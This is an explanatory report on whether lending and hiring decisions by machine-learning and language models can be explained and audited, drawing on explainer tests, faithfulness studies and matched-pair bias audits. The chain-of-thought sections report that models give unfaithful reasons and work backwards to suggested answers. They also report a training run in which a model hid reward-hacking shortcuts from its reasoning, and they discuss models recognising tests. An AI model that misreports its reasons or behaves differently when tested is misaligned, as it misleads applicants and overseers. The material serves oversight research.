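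In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*, Blattner and Spiess (2023) worked with FinRegLab to study whether lenders can explain the more accurate models well enough. They applied explanation tools from seven companies, along with some open-source ones, to the same set of models, which ranged from a logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of inputs. They judged whether the tools identified factors related to a model's predictions, whether different tools agreed, and whether the results helped people with tasks such as improving their chances of approval.

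FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023) concludes that some tools can reliably identify relevant factors even for complex models, provided the lender picks one that suits the model and the task. No tool was best at every task. The finding is more favorable to complex models than the work on deception and disagreement might suggest. But the companies tested knew researchers were evaluating them, and the result supports only lenders that check their tool on their own model, not those that install a popular program and copy its top four factors into a letter without checking.

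FinRegLab also found that explanations mattered less for reducing racial gaps than lenders tend to assume. The traditional approach is to find the inputs that contribute most to a gap and drop or adjust them, but in these tests it made the models less accurate and barely fairer. Automated searches through many alternative models produced smaller gaps with less loss of accuracy, and did not require explaining how a model worked first.

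### When should a regulator allow complex models?

Rudin's proposal would give up some accuracy in exchange for transparency. Blattner and colleagues work out mathematically when a regulator should accept that exchange. In their model, a lender wants accurate predictions, while the regulator also wants something else, such as similar scores across racial groups or a model that works in a recession. The regulator cannot absorb a formula with hundreds of inputs, so it sees only a summary, the linear formula in a few inputs that comes closest to the lender's scores.

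The regulator has two options. It can ban complex models, and then it understands and controls the whole formula. Or it can allow any model whose summary meets its requirements, and leave the lender to decide everything the summary does not capture. Allowing complex models is better for the regulator when

min E[(f − f* − xβ)²] < min E[(f* − zγ)²]

Here f is the score the lender would choose and f* is the score the regulator would choose. xβ is a simple formula in the few inputs used for the summary, and zγ is a simple formula in the few inputs used for the simple model. E is the average over applicants, and "min" means each formula is the best available. The left side is the part of the disagreement between the lender and the regulator that the summary misses. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that a simple model cannot reproduce. So the regulator should allow a complex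 model if its disagreement with the lender is easier to summarise than its own ideal score.

For example, let A be +1 if an applicant has never missed a payment and −1 otherwise, and let B be +1 for a long credit history and −1 for a short one. Each value is equally common, and A and B are unrelated. The regulator's ideal score is 0.45 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.10AB. The lender would give B a weight of 0.15, which the regulator thinks is too much because credit history is correlated with race. The regulator can examine only one input.

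| Policy | Resulting score | Average squared distance from the regulator's ideal |
|---|---|---|
| Allow only a simple model using A | 0.45 + 0.20A | 0.0200 |
| Allow any model, check the weight on A | 0.45 + 0.20A + 0.15B + 0.10AB | 0.0025 |
| Allow any model, check the weight on B | 0.45 + 0.20A + 0.10B + 0.10AB | 0 |

The ban gives the worst result because it discards everything B could contribute. Checking A changes nothing here, since the two sides already agree about A, but the lender's model is still closer to the ideal than the simple one. If the lender wanted a weight of 0.25 on B, the distance in the second row would rise to 0.0225, and the ban would be better than checking A. Checking B would still bring the distance to zero.

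A standard explanation program would probably have pointed the regulator to A, the input with the largest effect on scores. Blattner and colleagues call this a misalignment-agnostic explainer and prove that it is generally not the best choice. The regulator does better with a targeted explainer, which examines the inputs on which the regulator and the lender are most likely to disagree. If the concern is racial disparity, those are the inputs that best predict race, even if they have little effect on the average score.

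To test this, Blattner and colleagues used about 300,000 credit files of Americans who had opened a credit card in 2012. They built a boosted-tree model from more than 500 variables and estimated borrowers' race and ethnicity from names and locations. Without regulation, the lender would have been 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority applicants. An agnostic explainer reduced this gap to 0.9 points and a targeted one to almost zero, while the model remained a good predictor of default. Restricting the lender to a very simple model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

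This is a strong argument against banning complex models to reduce disparities. The regulator can also avoid the trick that Slack and colleagues used by computing the summary from real applicants' scores. But the lender in this theory only wants accurate predictions and obeys the rules, and the regulator knows what it wants. The CFPB no longer treats unequal results alone as a violation of ECOA, so it has less use for such a summary than a state regulator that still does.

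The results are also averages across many borrowers. Model B's lender could satisfy a regulator's limit on the overall racial gap and still wrongly tell applicant 5 that the problem was debt. Rudin's proposal would let applicant 5's lawyer discover the error by reading the formula. If the regulator allows a complex model, the lawyer needs a copy of the version that made the decision and permission to run it.

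## Can a language model's own account of its decision be believed?

A lender can avoid attribution methods by asking a language model to decide on an application and give a reason. The model might return "Refuse: debt payments are too high for this income", and the lender copies the reason into its letter. A recruiter can do the same with a CV. The reason will read well and probably fit the file, but a language model can write a fitting reason for almost any decision, and US lenders have to state the factors that actually counted.

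Language models write text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on what came before. If a model writes its decision first and its reason second, the reason cannot have contributed to the decision. Many newer models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This reasoning can affect the decision, but the model may also reach its answer without relying on it.

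### How a model added 36 and 59

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, traced what happened inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. They found two processes running in parallel. One estimated the answer as "near 92". The other used only the last digits and retrieved the memorised fact that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

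The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It described the method taught in schools: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. That method is correct, but it differs from the one the researchers had traced.

The researchers also tested the last-digit process by changing it. The same components were active when the model filled in the year of a journal citation, which required adding 36 to a year ending in 9. When the researchers swapped the "6 plus 9" component for a "9 plus 9" one, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

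Their explanation is that the model learned to add separately from learning to explain addition, which it did by imitating explanations in its training text. A model trained on many refusal letters that cite debt could likewise cite debt in its own letter, whatever led it to refuse.

In another example, the researchers gave the model a problem that involved multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by 5, and told it that someone had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model cannot calculate that cosine directly. It worked backwards, dividing 4 by 5, and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers suggested other answers, its written working led to those instead. Similarly, a loan officer who adds "this looks like a refusal to me" to the file could get back reasoning that works backwards from a refusal.

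### Tests with planted hints

Most people who use a model cannot trace its internals, but there is a cheaper test. A researcher asks a question, then asks it again with a hint that points to a wrong answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the researcher checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The score is

faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

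Chen and colleagues ran this test with six kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

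Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights are publicly available, using 498 multiple-choice questions. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and also depended on the hint.

| What the hint told the model | Acknowledged |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
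| A Stanford professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| Labels attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grading system expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Unauthorised access to the answer key had revealed this answer | 79.4% |

The top two hints are the most like the contents of a real loan or job file, which may include an earlier decision or a colleague's opinion.

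These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. The figures in the table come from a language model that judged whether the reasoning relied on the hint. A second procedure, which began with a keyword search, put the rate for the professor hint at 97.3% instead of 53.9%. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, against 39% in the earlier one. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the model may have changed and that the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. A regulator setting a minimum score would also have to specify the hints and the judge.

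Applicants usually see only the final answer, which is even less informative than the reasoning. In a rougher keyword count, the models mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that they only had to pick an option, not justify it. Either way, a lender that keeps only the final answer may be discarding the best clue to what influenced that answer.

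Models also leave things out of their stated reasoning when nobody has planted a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for such omissions on standard test questions. One warning sign is that a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and justifies each differently. Models that reason at length before answering were more faithful, but not entirely so. In a hiring study, the written reasoning did not reveal the models' bias.

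Written reasoning seems most trustworthy when the model needs it to do the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies that found this, and another in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. A model probably needs written steps for a hard mathematical proof but may not need them to decide on a short loan application, so evidence from difficult problems could make lending explanations look more trustworthy than they are.

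### When training penalises what a model writes

A developer can make a model's written reasoning less reliable by penalising what appears in it. Google saw this in a small training run that was not part of any product. A penalty for passing a task's checks without doing the task properly was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the run, mentions of shortcuts in the model's reasoning fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought the problem was shrinking. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If there were 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 of them unmentioned, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them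 unmentioned.

In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading process, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, give this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The effects may differ in size in other models, but a lender that penalised a model for mentioning postcodes could end up with explanations that leave them out while the decisions stay the same.

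Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that written reasoning can still help people monitor a model even when that reasoning is unfaithful. A developer who reads thousands of transcripts benefits from catching half the shortcuts, but a refused applicant needs the reason given for one particular decision to be right.

Some models may also put less of their reasoning into words. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses a technique called "recurrent depth" that lets it work outside the usual sequential reasoning (Slashdot, *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts*, 2026).

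### Can models report their own internal states?

A model might still have information about itself that an outsider could not reliably infer from its behaviour. Barez and colleagues call this the privileged access hypothesis. If it is true, developers might be able to train models to explain their decisions better than any outside program could.

The best-known evidence in favour of such self-reports comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026). Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, requires a self-report to be accurate and to depend on the internal state it describes. The model must also register that state in some form before putting it into words, and must not simply infer it from its own earlier text.

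Lindsey planted a known pattern in a model's activations so that the model's report could be checked against it. Adding a chosen pattern to a model's activations to see whether its output changes is called steering. In one trial, the pattern was the difference between the activations produced by text in capital letters and those produced by a control text. Lindsey had told the model, Claude Opus 4.1, that someone might plant a thought in this way. The model reported a planted thought and linked it to loudness or shouting. It did so before the pattern had visibly affected its writing, so it could not have inferred this from reading its own words.

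In another experiment, Lindsey inserted the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense. The model later described the word as an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted the concept of bread into the model's earlier activations, the model described the word as intentional. The model's account apparently depended on its earlier internal state, and altering that state was enough to make the account false.

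Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and identified planted concepts only about 20% of the time, even when the concepts were planted at the best strength and location. Lindsey writes that "failures of introspection remain the norm" and warns that the models may make up the details they add. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) further supports the basic finding. In its experiments, changing a model's hidden activations without changing the visible text also changed the model's reports.

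Other evidence is mixed. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained on records of that behaviour. In another experiment the paper describes, models' judgements about whether sentences were grammatical matched their own internal probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

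A model's apparent success at reporting on itself can also have an ordinary explanation. One model seemed able to report its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its word choices are. Later work, described in *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), showed that these reports followed the style of the text the model had just written rather than the actual setting, so anyone could have made the same guess by reading the text.

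*Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can explain their own activations better than other models can, but attributes this to how they are built, since a model already works with its own internal representations while another model has to learn to translate them. That is a fair objection to calling the ability introspection, but the name would matter little to a lender if the explanations were accurate.

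So far, training has not made models' accounts of their own decisions accurate enough to believe. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a particular edit to a prompt would have changed their behaviour. The models improved considerably, including on kinds of prompt they had not trained on. But a different model trained on the same records predicted the behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that the models had privileged access to their own decision-making. Training models to explain themselves in their own words worked less well. The explanations helped weaker models predict the explaining model's behaviour, but misled stronger ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

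### Are human reasons any better?

People often do not know why they decided something either. In a study Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported in 1977, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the one furthest to the right. None gave its position as a reason, and when the researchers asked whether position had mattered, nearly all said it had not. In a 2005 hiring study by Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen, people choosing a police chief rated education as more important when the male candidate had it than when the female candidate did, so they could pick the man and sincerely cite his qualifications.

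In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019) use evidence that human decisions are opaque to argue that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent people are. Zerilli and colleagues think that justifications for automated decisions, like human ones, should refer to aims and beliefs rather than internal workings. Experiments by Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that the public does apply a double standard. According to Young's (2022) summary for the British Psychological Society, the team's explanation is that people wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

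Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, reply that algorithms should meet a higher standard than people in some situations. In lending and hiring, the case for treating algorithms differently depends on what an investigator can do with the reason given.

A lawyer can question a manager under oath about a hiring decision, compare the answers with old emails and ask why a similar candidate got the job. The manager remembers the decision and risks punishment for lying. A lawyer can also question a language model, but the model generates each reply anew, has no record of the decision unless it is given the original file, and can't be punished for a false answer. The company that uses the model can still be liable for a false reason, which gives the company a motive to check the reason but does not make the model's account more accurate.

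These safeguards work best against people who know the truth and hide it. They would not have helped much with the shoppers, who believed what they said. An honest manager unaware of their own bias could get through a long cross-examination without contradiction.

A model's decision is easier to check than a person's, because an investigator can rerun it with one fact changed. A manager can't forget an applicant and judge the same file again with a different name on it. Karvonen and colleagues automated this kind of test for language models. Their program changes a prompt, collects up to 30 responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour occurs. A full investigation of one behaviour, with 5 to 15 such experiments, costs about $1 to $2.

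Suppose a language model refuses applicant 5 and blames high debt. The lender runs three versions of the application 30 times each, with these invented results:

| Version of the application | Refusals in 30 runs |
|---|---|
| As submitted | 28 |
| Debt lowered from 45% to 40% of income | 26 |
| Postcode changed to one with few defaults | 5 |

Lowering the debt reduces the refusal rate by about 7 percentage points, while changing the postcode reduces it by about 77. Karvonen and colleagues count a change of at least 50 points as a real effect and a change of 15 or less as no effect. By that measure, the debt explanation is false, and the lender knows this before sending the letter.

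The test changes only the postcode, so it can miss a model that takes the same information from elsewhere in the file, such as the name of a local employer. People also give unreliable reasons, but that does not justify passing on a model's reason unchecked when the check costs a couple of dollars.

A lender can also avoid asking the model for a reason. Young describes a method by Lyu and colleagues in which a language model translates a problem into code and running the code gives the answer, so the written steps are the ones that produced it. In lending, the model could read payslips and bank statements, fill in the figures and leave the decision to an ordinary scorecard. The model might still misread a payslip, but the applicant could correct the error by showing the payslip.

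## What can an audit of outputs establish?

An auditor who doesn't trust a model's stated reasons can test its decisions instead. Comparing inputs with outputs is one of the most common ways to audit a model, as Diakopoulos (2026) explains in *Auditing AI Behavior*, and it requires only black-box access.

### Changing only the name

In a matched-pair test, the auditor submits two applications that are identical except for the name and compares the decisions. Economists first used the method on human employers. In 2004 Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that, in Boston and Chicago, fictitious résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

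Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a similar test on 14 language models. They took 6,006 real job postings, built four pairs of candidates for each, and asked every model whether to call each candidate, yes or no. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of the 24,024 pairs. It chose only the White-sounding name in 953 of these and only the Black-sounding name in 443, so the gap was

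(953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.1 percentage points

in favour of White-sounding names. Every newer model showed either no clear gap or one in favour of Black-sounding names, of up to 3.0 points.

A group statistic such as an impact ratio compares different people, so an employer can reply that one group had more relevant experience. That reply fails in a test that changes only the name, because the two candidates have the same experience. If the model always gives the same answer to the same file, any difference between the two decisions must come from the name. Unlike an average, the test also identifies which applications the name affected.

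The gap alone can hide many of these cases, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 3.0 points but gave different answers in 3,643 pairs (15%). A model that changed 1,000 decisions in each direction would have no gap. An auditor should therefore report the number of changed decisions as well as the gap.

Some changes may have nothing to do with names, because a language model can answer the same question differently on different runs. An auditor can measure this variation by submitting identical applications twice. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu et al., 2026) describes a test with six groups of names. Even if a model treats all six equally, the difference between the highest and lowest groups will on average be about 2.25 times the difference between two runs, because six random numbers spread out more than two. An auditor who compared these two differences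 directly could mistake noise for discrimination.

Matched pairs also miss some discrimination that group statistics catch. Model B ignores names, so it would pass every name test even if its postcode rule refused Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants. Language models can also infer race from other clues. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one study in which models made racist decisions from dialect alone, and another in which the prose of résumés revealed candidates' identity after researchers had removed identifying details. An auditor needs refusal rates by group for real applicants, as well as tests on invented pairs.

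### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor runs 3,000 matched pairs and no decision changes. If the true rate of changed decisions is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit, with 95% confidence, is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 3,000 pairs, p is 0.000998, just under 0.1%. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to software that detects AI-written text and calculates that at least 2,995 clean cases are needed to bring the limit below 0.1%.

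Doctors use a shortcut for this limit, 3 ÷ n, where n is the number of cases. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who have seen no complications in a series of operations and might conclude that there is no risk. By this rule, 300 clean pairs give a limit of 1% and 30,000 give 0.01%. Even with a limit of 0.1%, a lender with a million applications a year could make up to about 1,000 decisions that depended on a name.

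The limit is also an average over cases like those tested. Suppose a model reacts to names only when the applicant has a foreign degree, and one applicant in 2,000 has one. A random sample of 3,000 applications would contain one or two such people on average, with a 22% chance of containing none. The auditor could then find no discrimination even if the model discriminated against every applicant with a foreign degree.

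The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. An auditor who made 3,000 pairs by putting 250 combinations of names on the same 12 résumés would learn much less than the formula suggests, because the model might react to names only on a kind of résumé not among the 12.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar arithmetic to tests that try to provoke harmful behaviour from AI models. Kaur argues that clean results are good evidence about common problems but poor evidence about rare ones. A set of 299 clean trials is enough to test for a problem that occurs 1% of the time, but only if the trials represent real use and the model has not simply learned to pass that kind of test.

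### A test of five current models

A clean result is more convincing if the auditor can show that the test would have found a disparity if there were one. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) put considerable effort into showing this in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They wanted to check a finding from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), which asked 14 models to judge requests for charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when rating requests one at a time, but penalised some groups when ranking them side by side. If hiring models behaved the same way, a company could change its audit result by changing the form of the question.

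Vohra and Ravikiran tested this in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 profiles for each field from AgentFairBench and put 40 names on each, making 480 applications per field. Five current models (Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3) evaluated the applications in three formats: a score from 1 to 5, a yes-or-no decision and a ranking of four candidates. Including additional checks, the study made 40,726 requests.

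The researchers planned 36 comparisons. In each field and format, they compared Black, Hispanic and Asian names with White names, and women's names with men's. About two would look significant by chance at the usual 5% level, so they applied a correction that requires stronger evidence. None of the differences was significant after the correction. In the yes-or-no hiring test, for example, the models shortlisted 56% of candidates overall, and the rate for Black names was 0.2 percentage points lower than for White names, which was within the margin of error.

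Black names received hiring scores 0.047 points higher than White names on the five-point scale, about half the advantage Lukk had found. The difference was not statistically significant after the correction, but Vohra and Ravikiran do not claim it is zero.

To find out what their test could detect, they planted disparities of known size in the triage rankings and ran their analysis on the altered data. Each unit of size below is roughly one place on a list of four.

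| Planted disparity | Disparity the analysis found | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis reliably detected a disparity of a quarter of a place, but not one of a tenth. The largest disparity in Lukk's rankings was 0.067 places, so the original test could easily have missed it. The researchers therefore had the five models rank 600 more lists of hiring candidates, which let them rule out a penalty for Black names of more than 0.052 places. The study's evidence against a disparity is weaker for lending and triage, because the researchers did not add lists for either, and the smallest disparities they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places, respectively.

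Candidates who came first on the list ranked 0.11 places higher than they otherwise would have. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect in the rankings. The estimates are too uncertain to show that position matters more, but the two effects are at least comparable. An employer that submits candidates in alphabetical order may be favouring people whose names begin with A. An auditor who always listed White names first could mistake the advantage of position for racial bias, so Vohra and Ravikiran gave each group every position equally often.

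They did make a similar mistake elsewhere, and report it in full. In the batch with reworded instructions for the hiring scores, they accidentally put Black names on weaker applications. Black names averaged 3.01 and White names 3.43, which looked like serious discrimination, but the effect of the new wording almost disappeared when they compared names on the same applications.

### When the model recognises the test

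Some of the ranking requests contained four applications that were identical except for the names, so the purpose of the test was obvious. The models ranked all four candidates equally every time, but they did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood. The instructions allowed ties, and there was little else to separate the candidates. The equal rankings do not establish fairness, because they do not show how the models treat names when candidates have different qualifications. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore based their ranking results on disguised tests, which mixed stronger and weaker applications.

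The researchers also showed each model its own request in a new session and asked what it had been for. In their own words, the models described 89% of the obvious tests as checks for fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. When given multiple-choice answers that included a fairness test, the models picked it for 70% of the disguised tests. But they also picked it for 74% of lists that contained no demographic comparison, so offering that option seems to have prompted the answer.

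A model that can identify a test when asked may not have noticed it during the test or changed its answer because of it. Lukk's experiment gives some reason to suspect that models might do both. When models divided $10,000 among claimants, the racial disparity was $36 in obvious tests and $121 in disguised ones. Models recognizing the obvious tests could explain the difference, but an equal split is also the natural answer to identical requests.

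Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of a product designed to behave differently when tested. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's page *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the company sold about 590,000 vehicles with software that detected an official emissions test and turned the full pollution controls on only during the test. In normal driving, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. Regulators began investigating after independent analysis by researchers at West Virginia University raised questions, according to *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, a 2015 press release from California's air regulator, CARB. In 2017, Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies.

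An auditor who uses only obvious tests could get a misleading result. Volkswagen designed its software to cheat on emissions tests, but a language model might learn to behave more carefully in tests without anyone intending it. The EPA then added screening for software like Volkswagen's to its checks. An auditor of a hiring tool could similarly mix altered copies of real applications in with the employer's ordinary ones.

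### How far a pass extends

Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies a model only for the interface and wording tested. If a model passes when it scores applicants one at a time, an employer cannot assume it will rank them fairly. They recommend testing several formats, planting a disparity to measure the audit's sensitivity, and checking that the applications assigned to each group are equally strong.

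This is good advice, but their own results give only limited support to the idea that format decides the outcome. They found no significant disparity in any format, and having the models return decisions through a software function instead of as text made no difference. Lukk's reversal is better evidence that format matters. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's requests on their five models, the results went in the same directions but were too uncertain to confirm the reversal.

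They also state several limits. They signalled race and gender only through names, which can also suggest social class. The 12 profiles in each field were synthetic and public, and five models are a small sample. They switched off the models' extended reasoning wherever they could, though an employer might leave it on. They warn that their results do not certify any system in use as fair.

Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking*, ran ten bias tests on the same ten models. Eight of the tests detected gender bias, but they agreed no better than chance on which models were more biased. The direction of the bias also varied. Tests that forced a model to choose mostly showed bias in favour of women, while free writing tended to follow stereotypes. A vendor could therefore pick the test on which its product does best, so an employer comparing products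 should choose the test before seeing the scores.

### What output tests settle and what they leave open

Output tests are well suited to measuring how much refusal rates differ between groups of real applicants, and whether a model gives the same answer to the same application twice. They can also measure error rates if someone knows the right answers. In lending, this is possible only for approved applicants, because the lender doesn't find out whether refused applicants would have repaid.

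The cause of a disparity is harder to establish. When a model has hundreds of inputs, an auditor has to guess which ones to change, and several may carry the same information. Changing a name does not fully settle the cause either, because the model might be responding to the social class the name suggests rather than to race.

An audit can also go out of date. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, asked language models whether to invest in a start-up, and how much, varying only the founder's name and university. Of the four models audited in September 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available through the same service under the same name a year later. It continued to offer more money to founders from elite universities, but the difference had shrunk by about a fifth, and an earlier preference for French names over White American ones had disappeared. No single change was conclusive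 under the strictest test, but the overall pattern had changed by more than chance would explain.

Replacing a model can also change the form a bias takes. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than others and gave the elite founders it funded much more money. In its successor, the gap in funding rates grew to 33 points, while the gap in amounts shrank sharply. An auditor who rechecked only the amounts would have concluded that the bias had mostly gone.

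New York City lets employers rely on a bias audit for up to a year, but Facchini found that model providers promise at most six months' notice of changes, and sometimes none. Facchini recommends recording the model version with every response and repeating the audit whenever the model changes. Recording the version name would not have been enough for GPT-4.1, whose results changed while the name stayed the same. An employer could also rerun a fixed set of test applications every month.

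## What does inspecting a model's internals add?

Testing a model with matched pairs does not show whether it is responding to race or to the social class that a name suggests. An auditor with white-box access can look for the model's representation of race, alter it and see whether the decisions change. The auditor can also look for biases that do not appear in the outputs.

### A hiring gap that appeared with realistic instructions

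*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) started with an ordinary matched-pair test. The researchers gave language models 111 real résumés for IT jobs, changed only the details that signalled race and gender, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompts contained little other context, interview rates differed between groups by at most about 2 percentage points.

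The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps of up to 12 points consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. In Mistral Small 24B, the racial gap grew from 2 points to 11. The researchers suspected that language about diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, but deleting it left gaps of similar size.

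Small changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Meta's description produced racial gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash when the models could answer only yes or no. Asking them to reason first removed the gaps, but telling them to be highly selective brought the gaps back. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant gaps in five newer ones, so employers should not expect the same figures today. Employers should still audit a model with the instructions they actually use.

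The models' written reasoning never mentioned race or gender, even though Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés depending on the candidate's apparent race and gender. One of these résumés described a long career in military IT. The model recommended an interview when the candidate was named Tamika Williams, judging the skills transferable, but rejected the same résumé under the name Todd Baker, partly for lacking experience at a modern technology company. An employer that read only one of these explanations would have no reason to doubt it.

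### Moving race and gender to the midpoint

Karvonen and Marks then tried to remove the gaps by editing the model's activations. The activations at one layer are a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If texts that signal a Black person and texts that signal a White person produce different activations on average, the line from one average to the other gives a "direction" for race.

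The researchers calculated directions for race and gender from a separate set of invented scenarios. They divided the difference between the two group averages by how much each activation normally varies, then scaled the result to a length of one. Call this direction u, the two group averages r₁ and r₂, and the activations for a new résumé v. The midpoint between the groups along u is

b = ½ (r₁·u + r₂·u)

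and the edit is

v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v·u is the résumé's position along the direction u. The edit moves that position to the midpoint and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The researchers applied this edit to race and gender together, at every layer and for every piece of the text.

Suppose a model has only two activations, u is (0.6, 0.8), and the group averages lie at 6 and 2 along u, so b is 4. A résumé produces activations of (6, 3) with a White-sounding name and (3.6, −0.2) with a Black-sounding one. These points also lie at 6 and 2 along u. The edit moves each of them 2 units towards the midpoint, and both end up at (4.8, 1.4). The rest of the model then receives the same numbers for both candidates, so it has to treat them alike. The edit would also erase any part of a difference in work experience that lay along u, but it would leave the rest of that difference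 intact.

Editing the four open-weight models usually reduced the gaps to below 1 point, and always to below 2.5. The edit also worked on résumés that had no names but hinted at race through a college. The models had favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory. An output test could not easily show whether race or something else about the colleges caused this. Race is the likelier explanation because an edit using a race direction calculated from unrelated text removed most of the gap, although that direction may also carry some information about social class.

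The edit had side effects, which varied from model to model:

| Model | Score on a general-knowledge test, before and after | Average interview rate with company details, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9%, 79.8% | 39.7%, 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7%, 75.2% | 79.6%, 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3%, 76.2% | 83.1%, 86.7% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2%, 69.5% | 53.5%, 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in interview rates mainly to the removal of bias, but that can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point gap by raising the less favoured group to the other group's rate would increase the average interview rate by 6 points, but the average rose by 13.5. The edit apparently also made the model more lenient overall, so an employer would need to check whether it was still choosing suitable candidates.

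An employer also needs access to a model's activations to make this edit. The researchers could not try it on GPT-4o, Claude or Gemini because they could only query those models. An employer that rents such a model would have to ask the developer to do it.

### Equal approvals with a racial signal inside

Karvonen and Marks began with a visible gap, whereas Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, looked for hidden bias in a model whose decisions appeared fair. Tripathy and Buckmann work at the Bank of England, but their paper is a preliminary draft that gives their own views, not the Bank's.

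They created 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications with the same income, credit score, loan and location, but with a White-sounding name on one and a Black-sounding name on the other. Gemma-3 12B, one of the models in the hiring study, approved 27.27% of the applications with White-sounding names and 27.13% of those with Black-sounding names. It gave different answers in 22 pairs, favouring the White-sounding name in 12 and the Black-sounding name in 10. The true gap in approval rates could be anywhere from about half a percentage point in favour of Black-sounding names to about three-quarters of a point in favour of White-sounding ones.

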